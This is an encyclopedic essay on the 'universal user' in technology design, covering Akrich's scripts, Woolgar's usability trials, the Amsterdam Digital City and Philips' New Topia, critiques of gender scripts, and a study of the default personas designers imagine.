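# The "universal user" in technology design: how products for everybody exclude people

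## How a product comes to assume a user

The "universal user" is the supposedly neutral person for whom designers make a product "for everybody". Designers seldom describe this person, yet the finished product works only for people who can see, read, reach, own or know certain things. The idea belongs to science and technology studies, a field in which sociologists and historians study how technologies take the form they do. The usual reference is a 2004 study of two Dutch online "digital cities", but much of the reasoning is older and starts from the fact that nobody can design a thing for use without assuming something about who will use it.

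A ticket machine on a railway platform sells to the general public. To use it, a passenger has to read the screen, because flat glass has nothing to feel, and reach it, often at a height that suits a standing adult better than someone in a wheelchair. They have to press one small button without touching the next and understand one of the few languages offered. Many machines no longer take cash, so the passenger also needs a bank card and perhaps a PIN. They need to know how the rail company spells the destination, what "off-peak" means on a public holiday, and whether a return ticket is valid tomorrow. People who already know these things tend not to notice that they are needed. The passenger has to do all this before the screen times out, with a train coming in. These requirements aren't listed on the machine, and quite possibly no one ever wrote them down.

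Researchers call a designer's picture of the future user a user representation. Rommes (2000), in *Gendered User-Representations*, distinguished explicit representations from implicit ones. Designers make explicit representations on purpose, by surveying users or trying out software on them. Implicit ones form without anybody deciding on them, for instance when designers treat themselves as typical users, a habit known as the I-methodology. A rail company may have surveyed its passengers but still use ticket machines with a thirty-second time-out set by a programmer who buys a ticket every morning and needs only ten seconds.

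The sociologist Madeleine Akrich held that implicit methods, such as designers' reliance on their own habits, are more powerful than explicit ones, such as surveys, though designers expect the opposite. Rommes found the same in her study of the Dutch digital city. Two researchers' cases cannot establish a general rule, but there is a fairly obvious reason to expect one. A survey result influences a design only when someone looks it up, while a designer's own habits can affect every small decision.

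### The script

In "The De-Scription of Technical Objects", a chapter in Bijker and Law's collection *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992), Akrich argued that designers guess at the tastes, abilities, motives and even political prejudices of the people who will surround an object, and that much of their work consists of "inscribing" those guesses in its technical content. She called the result a script because, like a film script, it sets out a space, roles and the actions that go with them. For the user, the script consists of the abilities, actions and responsibilities that the product requires. A simple tool's script is almost visible in its shape. Akrich borrowed two examples from François Sigaut: a two-handled hoe from Angola, made for women who work with a child on their back, and a labourer's stake that one person cannot drive in alone.

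In writing a script, designers also decide which tasks to delegate to the machine and which to leave to people. Akrich calls this distribution a "geography of responsibilities". At a railway ticket office, the clerk asks where and when the passenger is travelling, then picks the fare. A machine that lists nine fares by name leaves that choice to the passenger, who must answer to the inspector if they end up with an off-peak ticket on a peak train. The designers could instead have made the machine ask for a destination and departure time and offer only valid tickets. Both machines would sell the same tickets, but the first requires passengers to understand railway pricing.

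Akrich's most instructive case is a solar lighting kit that a French government agency wanted for poorer countries, partly to meet a need for light and partly to create a market for the French solar-cell industry. The kit had a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. Akrich went to Africa to see how people used it and found many obstacles. The wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so owners could not adapt the kit to rooms of different sizes. Shops outside the capital stocked neither the right tubes nor the watertight batteries. The installer forbade owners to call a local electrician and promised to come by twice a year instead. The only switch was on the lamp, which normally hung out of reach.

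Each of these decisions had a good reason. Direct current saved the power that a transformer would have wasted. Longer wires would have reduced performance. The odd plugs and sealed batteries kept people from meddling, and the designers left out a wall switch because it would have given people another way into the circuit. They wanted a kit that could not fail, and they had to satisfy the donor agency and the receiving government, neither of which would use the lamp. Akrich subtitled the episode "How to Produce a Non-User", but she is explicit that no one set out to exclude anybody. Sensible decisions can exclude users, without prejudice or even carelessness, when they solve someone else's problems.

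Before Akrich left Paris, she saw no significance in the plugs and the direct current. She understood why they mattered only when she could compare the user the designers had imagined with an actual one. Designers who never make that comparison, and critics who judge a product from its specifications, are in the same position as Akrich before her trip.

Scripts do not fully determine what people do. Akrich allowed that nobody may take up the role a script assigns, or that users may invent quite different roles, and she argued against technological determinism, the view that a technology's effects follow from the technology alone. Petrol generators fitted into life in rural Senegal much more easily than the solar kit did. An administration bought them for village youth groups, who lent or rented them out. The fuel tank made this simple because it separated the cost of owning the generator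 from the cost of running it for an evening. Even so, the arrangement left out some potential users, such as teachers in one village who needed light for evening classes but did not consider renting a generator.

In her third case, by contrast, an electricity network helped create the user it assumed. Village land in the Ivory Coast had been common property, which the elders allotted according to need. The electricity company wanted its lines on public land, so it needed a fixed boundary between public and private. Villagers therefore had to secure individual title to their plots, and they agreed because they expected electrification to bring better teachers and health care as well as power. In newly built towns, where few people paid income tax, local taxes were later collected through the electricity bill. The network assumed that each customer was an individual owner with a fixed address,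 and such customers had hardly existed there before. People adapt to fit a product's assumed user when the reward is large enough, so it is risky to conclude from widespread use that a product suited everyone from the start.

### Configuring the user

Akrich mostly worked backwards, from finished equipment to the people its designers had in mind. Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, watched such assumptions as they formed. He spent eighteen months as a participant observer in a company that made microcomputers, mainly for education, working as an assistant project manager on a new range built around Intel's 286 chip. His report, "Configuring the user", is a chapter in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). By configuring he meant both defining who a machine's users are and setting limits on what they are likely to do with it.

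Knowledge about users was scattered through the company, much of it hearsay, and each section claimed to understand users better than the others did. A technical writer asked the marketing department for a description of the target market and found there was none. A member of technical support recalled that engineers had once expected new owners to type in a long line of characters that would have meant nothing to an average teacher. People told stories about a school that had left its computer in the box for up to four months because the staff were too scared to unpack it.

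Staff kept talking about "the user", in the singular, though they hoped to sell to primary and secondary schools, colleges, universities, businesses, government offices and people doing computer-aided design. One of them told Woolgar that the trick was to find the "area of overlap that would suit them all", but when he asked himself what the best fit would be, he answered "Who knows?!" Woolgar thought the singular survived because it was useful inside the firm. A single user contrasts more sharply with "us" than a varied set of customers would, and the term lets one department accuse another of not knowing what the user wants. Woolgar was explaining office politics rather than exclusion, but this user, who stood for everyone outside the company and had no specified traits, is very close to what later writers call the universal user.

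The firm tested its ideas about users in usability trials, where people attempt ordinary tasks while observers take notes. The choice of subjects helps explain how those ideas survived. The firm wanted novices, but it couldn't use people off the street or students from the local polytechnic because it also wanted secrecy. When Woolgar offered himself as a naive user, a colleague told him sharply that nobody in the firm could see things as a user does. The subjects were two night-shift workers from the factory, the head of the section running the trials, a psychologist working temporarily for the firm, a technical writer and, after all, Woolgar.

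The trials took place in the sitting room of a terraced house near the factory, with a television and bookshelves to make it resemble an ordinary setting. The observers wanted to see natural behaviour but repeatedly had to tell subjects what that was. They asked one subject to act as if she were "doing it normally", and told another that a real buyer would know that Windows was already on the machine. They were coaching subjects to fit the same picture of the user that they were using the trials to check.

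In one trial, a woman named Ruth had to connect a printer. She compared the booklet with the sockets, moved round to the back of the computer, and finally said she must be "extremely thick" and asked for help. The task was in fact impossible, because the testers had given her a lead made for an older model. Woolgar uses the episode to show that the trial had been testing the computer, not Ruth. Though it is only one trial, it also suggests how a poor fit between product and user can stay hidden. Ruth blamed herself first, and the company might never have heard about the problem if observers had not been in the room.

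The people who make a machine also define its user. Engineers left computers open on their desks and reached inside whenever something failed. Customers got a sealed case with labels warning that opening it would void the guarantee, a manual giving the correct order of steps, and a telephone number to call when in doubt. With these, the staff decided which connections an owner could make, whose instructions counted, and when a person stopped being a proper user and became a nuisance. Woolgar accepted that this "never guarantees" obedience, but the staff could dismiss unexpected uses as bizarre.

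Woolgar's study has drawn two main criticisms. *Reconfiguring the user* draws on observations of teams using Rapid Application Development, a way of building software with users closely involved throughout. It argues that designers configure users, but that their own organisations and users also configure them. Users also interpret what they receive, and the boundary between designer and user is fluid. Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams chose Woolgar's chapter as an especially clear illustration of why their field should pay more attention to method, and they want linked series of studies in place of single "snap shot" ones. Both criticisms seem fair. The trials took place before any school had the computer, so they reveal little about who later struggled with it. They do show that a company can study users in good faith, even recording them on video, and still form a picture of the user that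 mostly reflects the company itself. Such a company can also do well commercially, as the firm Woolgar studied was growing by about a fifth every year.

### From "everybody" to the "universal user"

A chapter by the sociologist Susan Leigh Star in the same 1991 collection comes close to the later idea from the customer's side. Star, who was allergic to onions, once waited forty-five minutes at a McDonald's for a hamburger without them while everyone around her was served at once. After it happened again, she stopped asking, took an extra plastic knife and scraped the onions off. The chain looks like an ordinary, universal restaurant, she wrote, unless one is vegetarian, keeps kosher, is housebound, is too poor to eat out or is allergic to onions. Her example is deliberately minor. She could use the restaurant, but only by doing a small extra job that no one else had to do, and the exclusion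 that matters for the universal user includes such extra work as well as being shut out completely. Star also warned that endless customisation would not solve the problem, because some people will always fall between the categories, however many a company adds.

*Configuring the User as Everybody* (Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra, 2004) applied Woolgar's verb "configure" to two electronic communication networks from the 1990s, one public and one private. It argued that configuring the user as "everybody", together with the I-methodology, hindered the design of technologies for a varied public, and that designers ended up giving priority to men. Neither its title nor its abstract contains the words "universal user". The phrase it made known describes what designers do when they aim at all users without settling what any of them can do, own or want, while "universal user" describes the imagined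 person who results.

*L'intelligence artificielle générative et la marginalisation des savoirs minoritaires dans l'enseignement supérieur* (Tali Otmani, 2026), an article on generative AI and minority knowledge in universities, uses the French term "l'usager universel" and credits it to the 2004 study. The preceding sentence of the article draws on a 1987 text by Akrich, cited through a 2022 article on AI in higher education by two Quebec researchers, Simon Collin and Emmanuelle Marceau. Akrich's idea thus passed from the sociology of technology into French-language education research. The term may have spread the same way, but Tali Otmani cites the 2004 study directly.

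The idea of the universal user has changed since the 2004 argument, which centred on gender. Tali Otmani describes this user as young, able-bodied, Western, fluent in a dominant language and well connected to digital infrastructure, and lists the students whom this norm leaves out: those with disabilities, those from poorer backgrounds and those with another mother tongue. This account is much broader but, oddly, doesn't mention gender. The list is useful for deciding which exclusions to look for in a particular product, but the Dutch study alone is not evidence for all of them.

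It is also incomplete. Collin, in *Les enjeux éthiques de l'IA en éducation*, recalls Richard Dyer's argument that the makers of photographic equipment had light-skinned people in mind, so much so that photographers came to treat everyone else as a technical problem. Black pupils' faces came out with little detail in American school photographs. Skin colour is on neither list, but it was the trait that mattered for a camera. For the ticket machine, it might be height, or having grown up in a country where trains have off-peak fares.

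## Two Dutch digital cities designed for everybody

Oudshoorn and colleagues compared two Dutch services that took the form of virtual cities and aimed at everyone. De Digitale Stad ("the digital city", or DDS) was a public project in Amsterdam, and New Topia was a commercial service from the electronics company Philips. Both ended up with few users other than young men.

The design of DDS is the better documented of the two. *Gender in the Design of the Digital City of Amsterdam* (Rommes, van Oost and Oudshoorn, 1999) had already reconstructed it from archives and interviews with the people who built it. The interviews date from 1998, so the founders were explaining choices they had made four or five years earlier.

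### De Digitale Stad

In 1993 Marleen Stikker was helping to organise debates about Yugoslavia at De Balie, a political and cultural centre in Amsterdam. She learned how important e-mail was to people in war zones, and then explored Freenets, free community networks on the American model. She did not feel at home there. The people she met were "boys, mostly science students", who weren't discussing her issues. She thought that a service built around art and politics could attract a different crowd. The city council was interested because turnout at the previous local elections had been very low and the next ones were due in March 1994. It paid for a ten-week experiment. According to the project proposal of September 1993, access would be "extremely public-friendly, so that computer illiterates can participate too".

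Stikker gathered about thirty volunteers, mainly artists, graphic designers and people from media projects rather than engineers. Very few had any experience of the Internet. A planning group of four women and some fifteen men thought up metaphors to replace computer jargon, and a core group of three decided what they could program. The three were Stikker, Joost Flint, who wrote most of the policy documents and the manual, and Felipe Rodriguez, the main programmer. Rodriguez came from HackTic, four male hackers who had been the first in the Netherlands to connect private individuals to the Internet. None of the three had studied computing, and Rodriguez had once managed a restaurant. The team was more mixed than was usual for such projects, but it included none of the "ordinary citizens" for whom it was building DDS, and everyone in it already found the new technology fascinating.

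The founders arranged public terminals because reaching DDS from home required a computer, a phone line and a modem, which even the designers found difficult to install. *The Digital City (De Digitale Stad)* (1994), the founders' announcement of 3 January 1994, preserved in the Fun_People Archive, lists the city hall, the public library, the Amsterdam Medical Centre, De Balie and the Stedelijk Museum among the sites. Another terminal went into an old people's home. Access cost nothing beyond the phone call. Nobody studied how men's and women's use of the terminals differed, but designers described the typical user as a twenty-year-old man.

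An alderman opened DDS on 15 January with an e-mail to the American vice-president, Al Gore. Within a week it had more than 3,500 residents, and Amsterdam's shops had sold out of modems. DDS had to double its original twenty modem lines because callers were queuing, and those who waited were probably already very keen to be online.

The interface was simple at first. The designers took FreePort, the menu program of the American Freenets, and developed its city metaphor much further. Residents picked a numbered option from a list, such as the post office for e-mail, the town hall for local politics or the central station for the rest of the Internet. The designers translated most of the text into Dutch but ran out of time for the command keys. A beginner could probably have coped with this version. But the founders did not want to offer what Stikker called an "amputated" Internet, and they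 admitted to some "not invented here" feeling as well. So Rodriguez built in about six other software packages, after almost no discussion. The same key could then do different things, depending on which program the resident was using.

Residents also had to know how a tree of menus works, in which each choice opens another list. HELP was the first item on the main menu, but residents could not call it up when the program started. Corinna Bath, a German researcher on gender and computing, writes that they reached it only after several steps (Bath (2012), in *Wie lässt sich die Vergeschlechtlichung informatischer Artefakte theoretisch fassen*). Rodriguez didn't regard any of this as a defect. He had learned his way around the Internet by trying things, and he thought discovering things was fun. When he talked about what users wanted, he laughed and said that the system "was not built because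 people wanted it so badly". He and his colleagues thought the Internet was important and wanted to show people what it could do.

Flint wrote the manual in the same spirit. He learned the system, then wrote down how he had done it, and said the result was "very much written from my own experience". He estimated that about 2,000 copies sold, some to people who had travelled across the country because DDS distributed it only in Amsterdam. Flint wrote in it that DDS might not be as simple as readers would like, but that the basics were fairly easy for "anyone who has worked with a computer before". So between September and January, the computer illiterates named in the proposal had dropped out of the intended audience, although Rommes and colleagues found that the team never consciously chose which groups DDS was for. Akrich's solar engineers had solved the problems of donors and governments,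 whereas the founders of DDS mostly solved one of their own: how to get as much of the Internet as possible through a modem.

In April 1994 Kees Schalken and Pieter Tops surveyed the residents. Only 9 per cent were women, and most residents were young and highly educated. 33 per cent had little or no experience of computer networks, so DDS did bring newcomers online. Rommes, who counts only residents with no such experience at all, gives 20 per cent. Neither figure is a good measure of computer illiteracy, because someone who has never used a network may have used a computer for years. The survey also missed anyone who had given up because of trouble with the modem or the menus. The organisers knew that their population was lopsided, but they did not treat this as urgent, least of all the gender imbalance. The proposal for the project's second phase called DDS a big success "because of the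 public interest in it", which its author judged by the large number of residents.

In October 1994 the designers replaced the original with DDS 2.0, a graphical interface on the World Wide Web. It needed a 386 computer or better, a colour monitor and a fast modem, and women in DDS generally had older equipment than the men. The designers kept a text version for people with older machines, but it differed from the one those people had learned, and the designers called it "annoying" to navigate. Residents now had to switch programs to talk to each other, which inconvenienced women more because they contacted fellow residents more often. Bath notes that the public terminals disappeared around the same time.

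Some residents had asked for an elected city council. The policy-makers refused, partly because the residents were not the kind of people they wanted to attract. That was a fair concern, since nine in ten residents were men, but the policy-makers never asked the people they did want to attract, either. Residents with ideas for the interface had to do the programming themselves, which limited participation in the design of a city meant for everybody to residents who could program. The four who joined the design team were all male hackers.

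Some years later, in *Worlds Apart*, Rommes studied the interface with ten first-time users from more varied backgrounds than the usual resident. Her thesis outline, *Introduction of my research on 'gender in a digital city'*, identifies the city metaphor of DDS 3.0 as a major obstacle for first-time users. The founders had adopted the metaphor to spare newcomers the jargon. It was probably an obstacle because "post office" is a good label for e-mail only if one already knows what e-mail is, and "square" or "central station" is even less helpful to a newcomer.

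### New Topia

Rob van der Haar, who worked on New Topia as a design student at Philips Research, described the virtual city in 1996, shortly before its launch. People could use it without a computer, through an ordinary telephone and a television with teletext, which showed pages of text on the screen. They moved a character through the city, talked to other people by voice, played games, looked up information and bought things. Philips planned to introduce it in the Netherlands and Belgium, and probably in Britain.

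Philips wanted New Topia to be a place for entertainment and company, and it hoped that other firms would offer services there, so it had good commercial reasons to reach as many households as possible. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study by Oudshoorn and colleagues, New Topia's designers were mostly men and did only limited testing before the launch, with more extensive tests with the public coming afterwards. The main users turned out to be young single men without computers. The combination of television and phone line put off the other groups Philips had hoped to recruit, and they did not find the services compelling.

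One possible reason the combination of television and telephone put people off is that households usually share both, and a session on New Topia would have tied them up. A man living alone could play all evening without keeping anyone from the news or a phone call. If this is right, the script required users to have the television and telephone to themselves, a requirement designers would not have thought to list.

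### Why "everybody" became young men

Oudshoorn and colleagues explain both outcomes in the same way. A team that designs for everybody names no group, so it never has to specify what its users can do, what they own, or why they would use the product. But the team still has to make decisions that depend on who the users are. Whether to put help on the opening screen, for example, depends on how easily users get stuck. The designers answer such questions from their own experience, and since they don't notice that they have made a choice, they see no reason to check it. The finished product then requires their skills and appeals to their interests, and people who share neither stay away.

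Most of this is well documented for DDS. Flint said outright that he had worked from his own experience, Rodriguez came close to saying so, and the result is in the manual. The claim that confusing keys kept women away is weaker. Beginners may well have found the keys confusing, but many people, women included, may never have got as far as a menu.

The 9 per cent also has simpler explanations. Most computer owners were men, and DDS was hard to reach without a computer. Its subject matter may also have mattered, because the discussions covered topics such as city planning and the expansion of Schiphol airport, in a country where more men than women took part in politics. New Topia weakens both explanations, because it needed no computer and offered games and chat instead of local elections, yet still attracted mainly young men. Rommes and colleagues had also expected public terminals to make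 up for fewer women owning computers, but figures from a community network in Santa Monica, California, did not bear this out, which suggests that computer ownership was not the only cause. But New Topia shows only that a service can end up with mainly young male users without the influence of computer ownership or politics. In Amsterdam, those two factors might still account for most of the gap.

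The paper's theory that designers build for people like themselves fits New Topia less neatly than DDS. By that theory, New Topia's users should have resembled the staff of a Philips research laboratory, who must have worked with computers all the time, but they were people who didn't own one. Perhaps the two groups were alike in age, sex and a taste for exploring, and young men with computers had better things to play with. That is a reasonable guess, but a researcher who can decide afterwards which traits the two groups needed to share will nearly always find a match.

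Another possible explanation is that young men heard about both services first, and the New Topia case does not rule this out. An English announcement of DDS circulated by e-mail among people who were already online. Newspapers covered the opening and the organisers planned programmes on local television, but stories about modems mostly interest people who have thought of buying one.

*Gender and the Design-Process of the First Digital City in the Netherlands* reports that women's 9 per cent share of DDS users was no higher than their share elsewhere on the Internet, even though DDS had Dutch menus, free accounts and public terminals, which most of the Internet lacked. Either the interface had little effect on women's participation, or the six added packages cancelled out any gains from the friendlier parts.

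In the April survey, women rated the interface's ease of use more highly than men did. Rommes uses this to argue that the redesign answered a need felt mainly by men, which seems right. The result is harder to reconcile with the claim that the original interface suited men better. But the women who answered had already got past the modem, the busy lines and the menus, so they were probably more determined or more experienced than most.

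Settling the matter would require a comparison, for example with another Dutch city that ran plain FreePort with the same publicity but without the extra packages. The redesign of October 1994 was close to such a test, because the interface changed while the name and the city stayed the same, but Rommes gives no figure for the share of women afterwards. The two cases are also not entirely independent, because van der Haar, who worked on New Topia, was responsible for redesigning DDS's web interface at the start of 1995. Both services were Dutch, imitated a city and had mostly male designers. The study includes no product for everybody that reached a mixed public, and no product that similar designers made for a specific group. It gives good grounds for thinking that well-meaning designers use themselves as the model when they haven't specified a user, and that a profit motive doesn't stop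 them. It would take many more cases to find out how often this happens and how much of the imbalance among users it explains.

### Gender scripts and their critics

Bath (2009) observed that research on gender and technology mostly looked at users, or at the part technology plays in people's sense of being men or women. Few studies examined how software becomes gendered, so the work on DDS filled a gap. Its main tool was the gender script, a script in Akrich's sense whose demands follow a gendered pattern.

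Some gender scripts are deliberate. Ellen van Oost, who co-wrote the 1999 article, traced one through the electric razors made by Philips, the company behind New Topia. As Bath retells the case, the women's razors that Philips introduced in 1950 were almost the same as the men's, but pink. By the end of the decade they looked like large lipsticks and came with a perfumed cushion to cover the smell of motor oil. Men's models eventually had an electronic display and screws that let the owner open the casing, while a woman could not open hers without more or less wrecking it. Van Oost concluded that the designers had pictured women as afraid of technology. The founders of DDS did not picture women in particular, so a claim that their script was masculine needs a basis other than their image of women.

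Oudshoorn and colleagues explained the failure to reach the intended audience partly by Sherry Turkle's argument that boys learn computers by trying things out more often than girls do, and partly by "the gender identity of the designers". The few women on the DDS team, they wrote, had largely adopted "a masculine design style".

Catharina Landström objected in 2007 that this account, which Bath also finds questionable, treats gender inconsistently. In it, the men's masculinity is stable and strong enough to shape software, while the women designers' femininity gives way to the demands of the job. Yet among the women who never used DDS, femininity is fixed and strong enough to keep them out. Landström wanted researchers to treat gender as "something emerging in the processes in which people and technology enmeshed". For DDS, that would mean asking how the work itself came to be divided, with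 women mostly in creative, assisting and policy jobs while male hackers did most of the programming.

The objection is a good one, and Stikker's role strengthens it. She had felt out of place on networks full of science students and founded DDS for people unlike them. She also wanted to give its users the whole Internet, which is why the interface became so hard to use. If that choice counts as masculine because it suited experienced users, then "masculine" means little more than "like DDS" and can't explain why DDS turned out as it did. A women's group from outside the team, rather than its female designers, eventually set up a women's square in the third version. The group had some trouble because the interface had by then become hard to change.

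Van Oost's version of the gender script is more careful about users. She wrote in 2003 that scripts can be inviting or inhibiting but do not force an identity on anyone. A woman can take her Ladyshave apart anyway, or buy the men's model. This answers the charge that women who stay away are just acting out their gender, but it doesn't help with the designers. Rommes and colleagues partially answered that by calling the DDS designers masculine in their experience of technology and their attitude to it, whatever their sex. That would work if someone had measured those attitudes separately from the product, but nobody did so in the DDS studies.

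Bath goes further and rejects the idea that gender is settled before people design and use technology. From the philosopher Judith Butler she takes the view that gender is something people do repeatedly, under pressure from norms. The physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad adds that material things take shape in the same process. For example, a teenage boy might enjoy guessing his way through DDS, while his mother presses the wrong key, lands in another program and decides that she is no good with computers. In Bath's view, neither was a fixed type of user beforehand. Using DDS helped to make him confident and her wary, and it helped to make DDS a thing for boys, which in turn affects who works on the next version. Bath still holds designers responsible, because she follows Barad and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman in holding that people and machines do not share agency equally. She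 also finds the script too narrow a concept for computing, because it covers only images of users, while many gendered assumptions enter earlier, in basic research, such as when researchers decide how to represent knowledge in a machine.

This removes the inconsistency, but it's much harder to test than a claim about who learns by trial and error, and it gives a designer with a deadline little guidance. Rommes, Bath and Maass (2012) more or less concede this second problem in *Methods for Intervention*, where they find it hard to name cases in which designers have used such studies. By then Rommes, one of the 2004 authors, was also wary of the obvious remedy, a checklist for designing with women in mind. She and her co-authors cite the criticism that such lists harden the division between women and men. A version of DDS with a gentle, step-by-step menu for women would have had the same problem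 as the Ladyshave. *Searching for Structure*, a recent review of research on gender and interface design, reports a related worry that designers who merely serve existing needs can reinforce the norms behind them.

Rommes, Bath and Maass put more hope in changing how designers work, though they don't expect any method to guarantee better technology. One of their examples is "mind scripting", which Doris Allhutter tried in game design and search engine development. Design teams use it to bring out and question the assumptions behind their own decisions. It directly addresses the I-methodology and doesn't require a theory of how women learn.

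Much of the DDS story holds without such a theory. DDS required people to press unfamiliar keys without worrying too much about what would happen. A survey could have established how many women, men or people over seventy would do that in 1994, and the numbers have surely changed since. Rommes moved in this direction in 2002, in a passage that Bath quotes, when she suggested that researchers could look for scripts of age, race, education and physical requirements in the same way as gender scripts. A study of the age script of DDS might have begun with the terminal in the old people's home.

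## Three stand-ins for the user: the designer, the typical person and the average

Designers who have not decided who their users are can end up designing for themselves, for the person they picture when they think of "a user", or for the average values in a table of measurements. Designers are real people, but often unusual ones. The person they picture is usually a stereotype. An average may describe nobody, even when it is based on excellent data. A team that has learned to avoid one of these stand-ins can easily fall back on another.

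### The designer

Whether the I-methodology misleads designers depends on how much they have in common with users in the traits that matter for the product. A left-handed designer can safely treat herself as the model user of a spreadsheet, but probably not of a pair of scissors.

Designers often use themselves as stand-ins for the user, which costs nothing, and the designer is always available. *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?* (Turner and Turner, 2010) discusses a 1996 survey by Hasdogan in which product designers tended to model users on themselves or their colleagues.

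Using the designer as a stand-in can also work well when designers are users themselves, or used to be. In the 1970s Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, found that users had initiated 80 per cent of the inventions in medical instruments, although managers of research departments had told him that their products came from their own laboratories. A surgeon who designs a clamp for her own operations knows things that a manufacturer would not think to ask about, but she may also make the handles to fit her own hands, which may not suit other surgeons.

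Savolainen and Hyysalo, in *User Representations as a Design Resource*, describe a company whose designers had to rely on such inside knowledge. Between 2014 and 2018 they studied a maker of industrial machinery, mainly through interviews and project meetings, as it developed its first battery-powered device. Management's secrecy rules kept the designers from studying outside users or testing anything on them, so they turned to colleagues who had once worked for the firm's customers or in similar places. At a piano maker, these would have been former pianists and piano tuners. Every employee had also used the machines on a compulsory two-day course, and the industrial designer had spent a few days as an apprentice in the trade. For other ideas, the team looked at backpacks and at carrying cases for tennis rackets, trumpets and biathlon rifles.

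The device got great reviews in the final round of testing, though some of the praise may have come from the in-house users who had advised on the design, since they also took part in the tests. Still, the machinery firm seems to have done much better than the microcomputer company that Woolgar studied, where secrecy also kept outsiders away from the trials. The machinery firm's in-house users had done the job themselves, while Woolgar's subjects were factory and office staff standing in for teachers.

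Savolainen and Hyysalo conclude that the I-methodology is too crude a category. The term covers both a designer who draws on years of work in a trade and one who draws on what she does at weekends, though the two are doing quite different things. A review they cite found that designers get their picture of users from more than thirty kinds of source. They add that involving real users doesn't end the guesswork, because people who help design a future product have to imagine their future selves using it.

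These are good objections, but they come from a case that favours them. The device was for professionals in particular lines of work, so a few former practitioners could cover most of what mattered. A product for the general public will always have some users who are unlike anyone at the firm, and designers who consult only themselves cannot tell which ones.

A more varied team does not necessarily solve the problem, as DDS shows. Its main founder, Marleen Stikker, was a woman who started it for people who felt as out of place on existing networks as she did. But she recruited through her own contacts, who were mostly people already interested in computers and therefore mostly men. Rommes and colleagues report that she had no particular interest in women's issues and did not seek out women. One of the women who moderated the discussions soon adapted her style to existing Internet conventions.

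According to Rommes, women were already scarce among DDS's users when a more mixed team ran it, before a team of six men and one woman redesigned it. The designers' fascination with new technology set them apart from a computer-shy resident of Amsterdam more than their sex did, and a team with equal numbers of women and men can still include nobody who dislikes computers.

### The typical person

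Some designers know that they are unusual, so they picture somebody else, usually a stereotype. Stereotypes save effort and are often accurate enough. Turner and Turner give the example of someone looking for a school caretaker, who will approach an older man before a young woman. A wrong guess there leads only to an awkward question, but in a product it can do much more harm. Turner and Turner cite a study by Hofmann of early word-processing software, whose designers assumed that the secretaries using it would always be novices, although people who type all day soon become experienced.

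Critics of technology often describe the default persona, the person designers picture, as a young, white, well-off man. The evidence for this came mostly from finished products. In *Characterizing the Default Persona During Design*, Sim, Radka and colleagues (2025) measured the default persona directly by asking people to imagine a user and examining whom they imagined.

They first asked 130 people in the United States which of twenty technologies they would like to own, regardless of price, and chose four products from the answers. Similar shares of women and men wanted a smart watch that tracks health (79 and 80 per cent) and a home security system with remote control of lights and doors (79 and 78 per cent). More women than men wanted a social media platform (66 and 50 per cent). Augmented-reality glasses, which lay virtual images over the real world, appealed to 83 per cent of men and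 32 per cent of women.

The researchers randomly assigned each new participant one of the four products and asked them to "imagine a person living in the U.S." who used it. Participants gave this person a first name and answered eight questions on topics such as the person's average day, education and character. The researchers did not mention gender until the end, to see which pronouns people would use unprompted. Psychologists treat what comes to mind most readily as a sign of what people consider typical. Two coders read all the answers and agreed on the gender of every imagined user.

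Sim and colleagues ran the study with three groups. Of 213 lay people, 69 per cent described a man. So did 76.5 per cent of 34 students on a professional master's programme that normally requires two years' work in software, and 75.8 per cent of 182 online participants who had worked as software developers, software engineers or product managers. Two of the lay people imagined someone non-binary or genderfluid, and none of the experts did. The shares who imagined a woman varied a good deal between products:

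| Product | Women among those who wanted it | Lay people who pictured a woman | Student experts who pictured a woman | Online experts who pictured a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health watch | 49% | 34.6% | 0% | 24.4% |
| Security system | 49.5% | 17.9% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Social media | 56% | 56% | 55.6% | 42.6% |
| Augmented-reality glasses | 27% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| All four | | 29.6% | 23.5% | 24.2% |

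Only eight or nine students considered each product, so their column is mainly illustrative. The security system is the clearest case. Women and men wanted it equally, but 87.5 per cent of the online experts pictured a man using it. Social media is the exception. Most lay people pictured a woman using it, and although a smaller share of the online experts did, that share did not differ significantly from women's share of the population.

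Women pictured a woman far more often than men did. Among the lay people, 44 per cent of women and 13.5 per cent of men did so. Among the online experts, the figures were 50 and 17.5 per cent. Even for social media, fewer than a quarter of the lay men pictured a woman, and one in twenty of the male online experts who considered the security system did.

The I-methodology, in which people imagine a user like themselves, may explain part of this, but not all of it. Only about a fifth of the lay women pictured a woman using the security system, so most imagined somebody unlike themselves. Similarly, 12 of the 34 students described themselves as white, but 18 imagined a white user. At least for some products, people seem to share a picture of the typical user that can override their own example.

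Expert women pictured women slightly more often than lay women did, and expert men slightly more often than lay men, although Sim and colleagues call the experts' bias comparable to that of lay people, "if not stronger". The experts' overall figure is lower only because 144 of the 182 were men, while the lay group had more women than men. If both groups had been half women and half men, about 34 per cent of the experts and 29 per cent of the lay people would have pictured a woman. There were only 34 expert women, too few to conclude that experience in technology reduces the bias, but there is no sign here that it increases it. The figures do suggest that who is on a team affects whom its members picture, even if, as at DDS, it doesn't determine what the team builds.

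The imagined users were alike in race, age and education as well as gender. Roughly three quarters of those described by lay people and by online experts were white, and most were in their twenties or thirties with a college education. Lay people imagined only 7.5 per cent of their users as fifty or older, although a tenth of the lay participants were themselves at least 55. The online experts described 21 of their 138 imagined men as tech-savvy, or something similar, but only one of their 44 women. "Smart" was among the five most common descriptions of users of the watch, the security system and the glasses, but not of social media users, who were commonly described as kind and outgoing instead.

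Some of the preference for men in the headline figures may have little to do with technology. Earlier research, which Sim and colleagues cite, found that people asked to describe the most typical person they could imagine also tended to describe a man, and nobody in the new study imagined a person without a product for comparison. The differences between products show that technology still plays some part.

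The task also let each participant name only one user. If 73 per cent of the people who want augmented-reality glasses are men, a participant who knows this can sensibly name a man, and if everyone reasons that way, everyone names a man. So the figure for the glasses is weak evidence of bias, though the same reasoning doesn't justify participants' choices for the watch and the security system. Sim and colleagues answer that a lack of interest among women is no reason to leave them out, because designing without them may keep their interest low. That seems right as advice to designers, but it doesn't make the guess about who uses the glasses any less accurate.

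The same reasoning suggests how a mild belief about users can lead to a serious exclusion. A designer who thinks, perhaps correctly, that 60 per cent of users are men will probably picture a man when she imagines a single user. If she then considers only him, she leaves out the other 40 per cent, even though she knows they exist.

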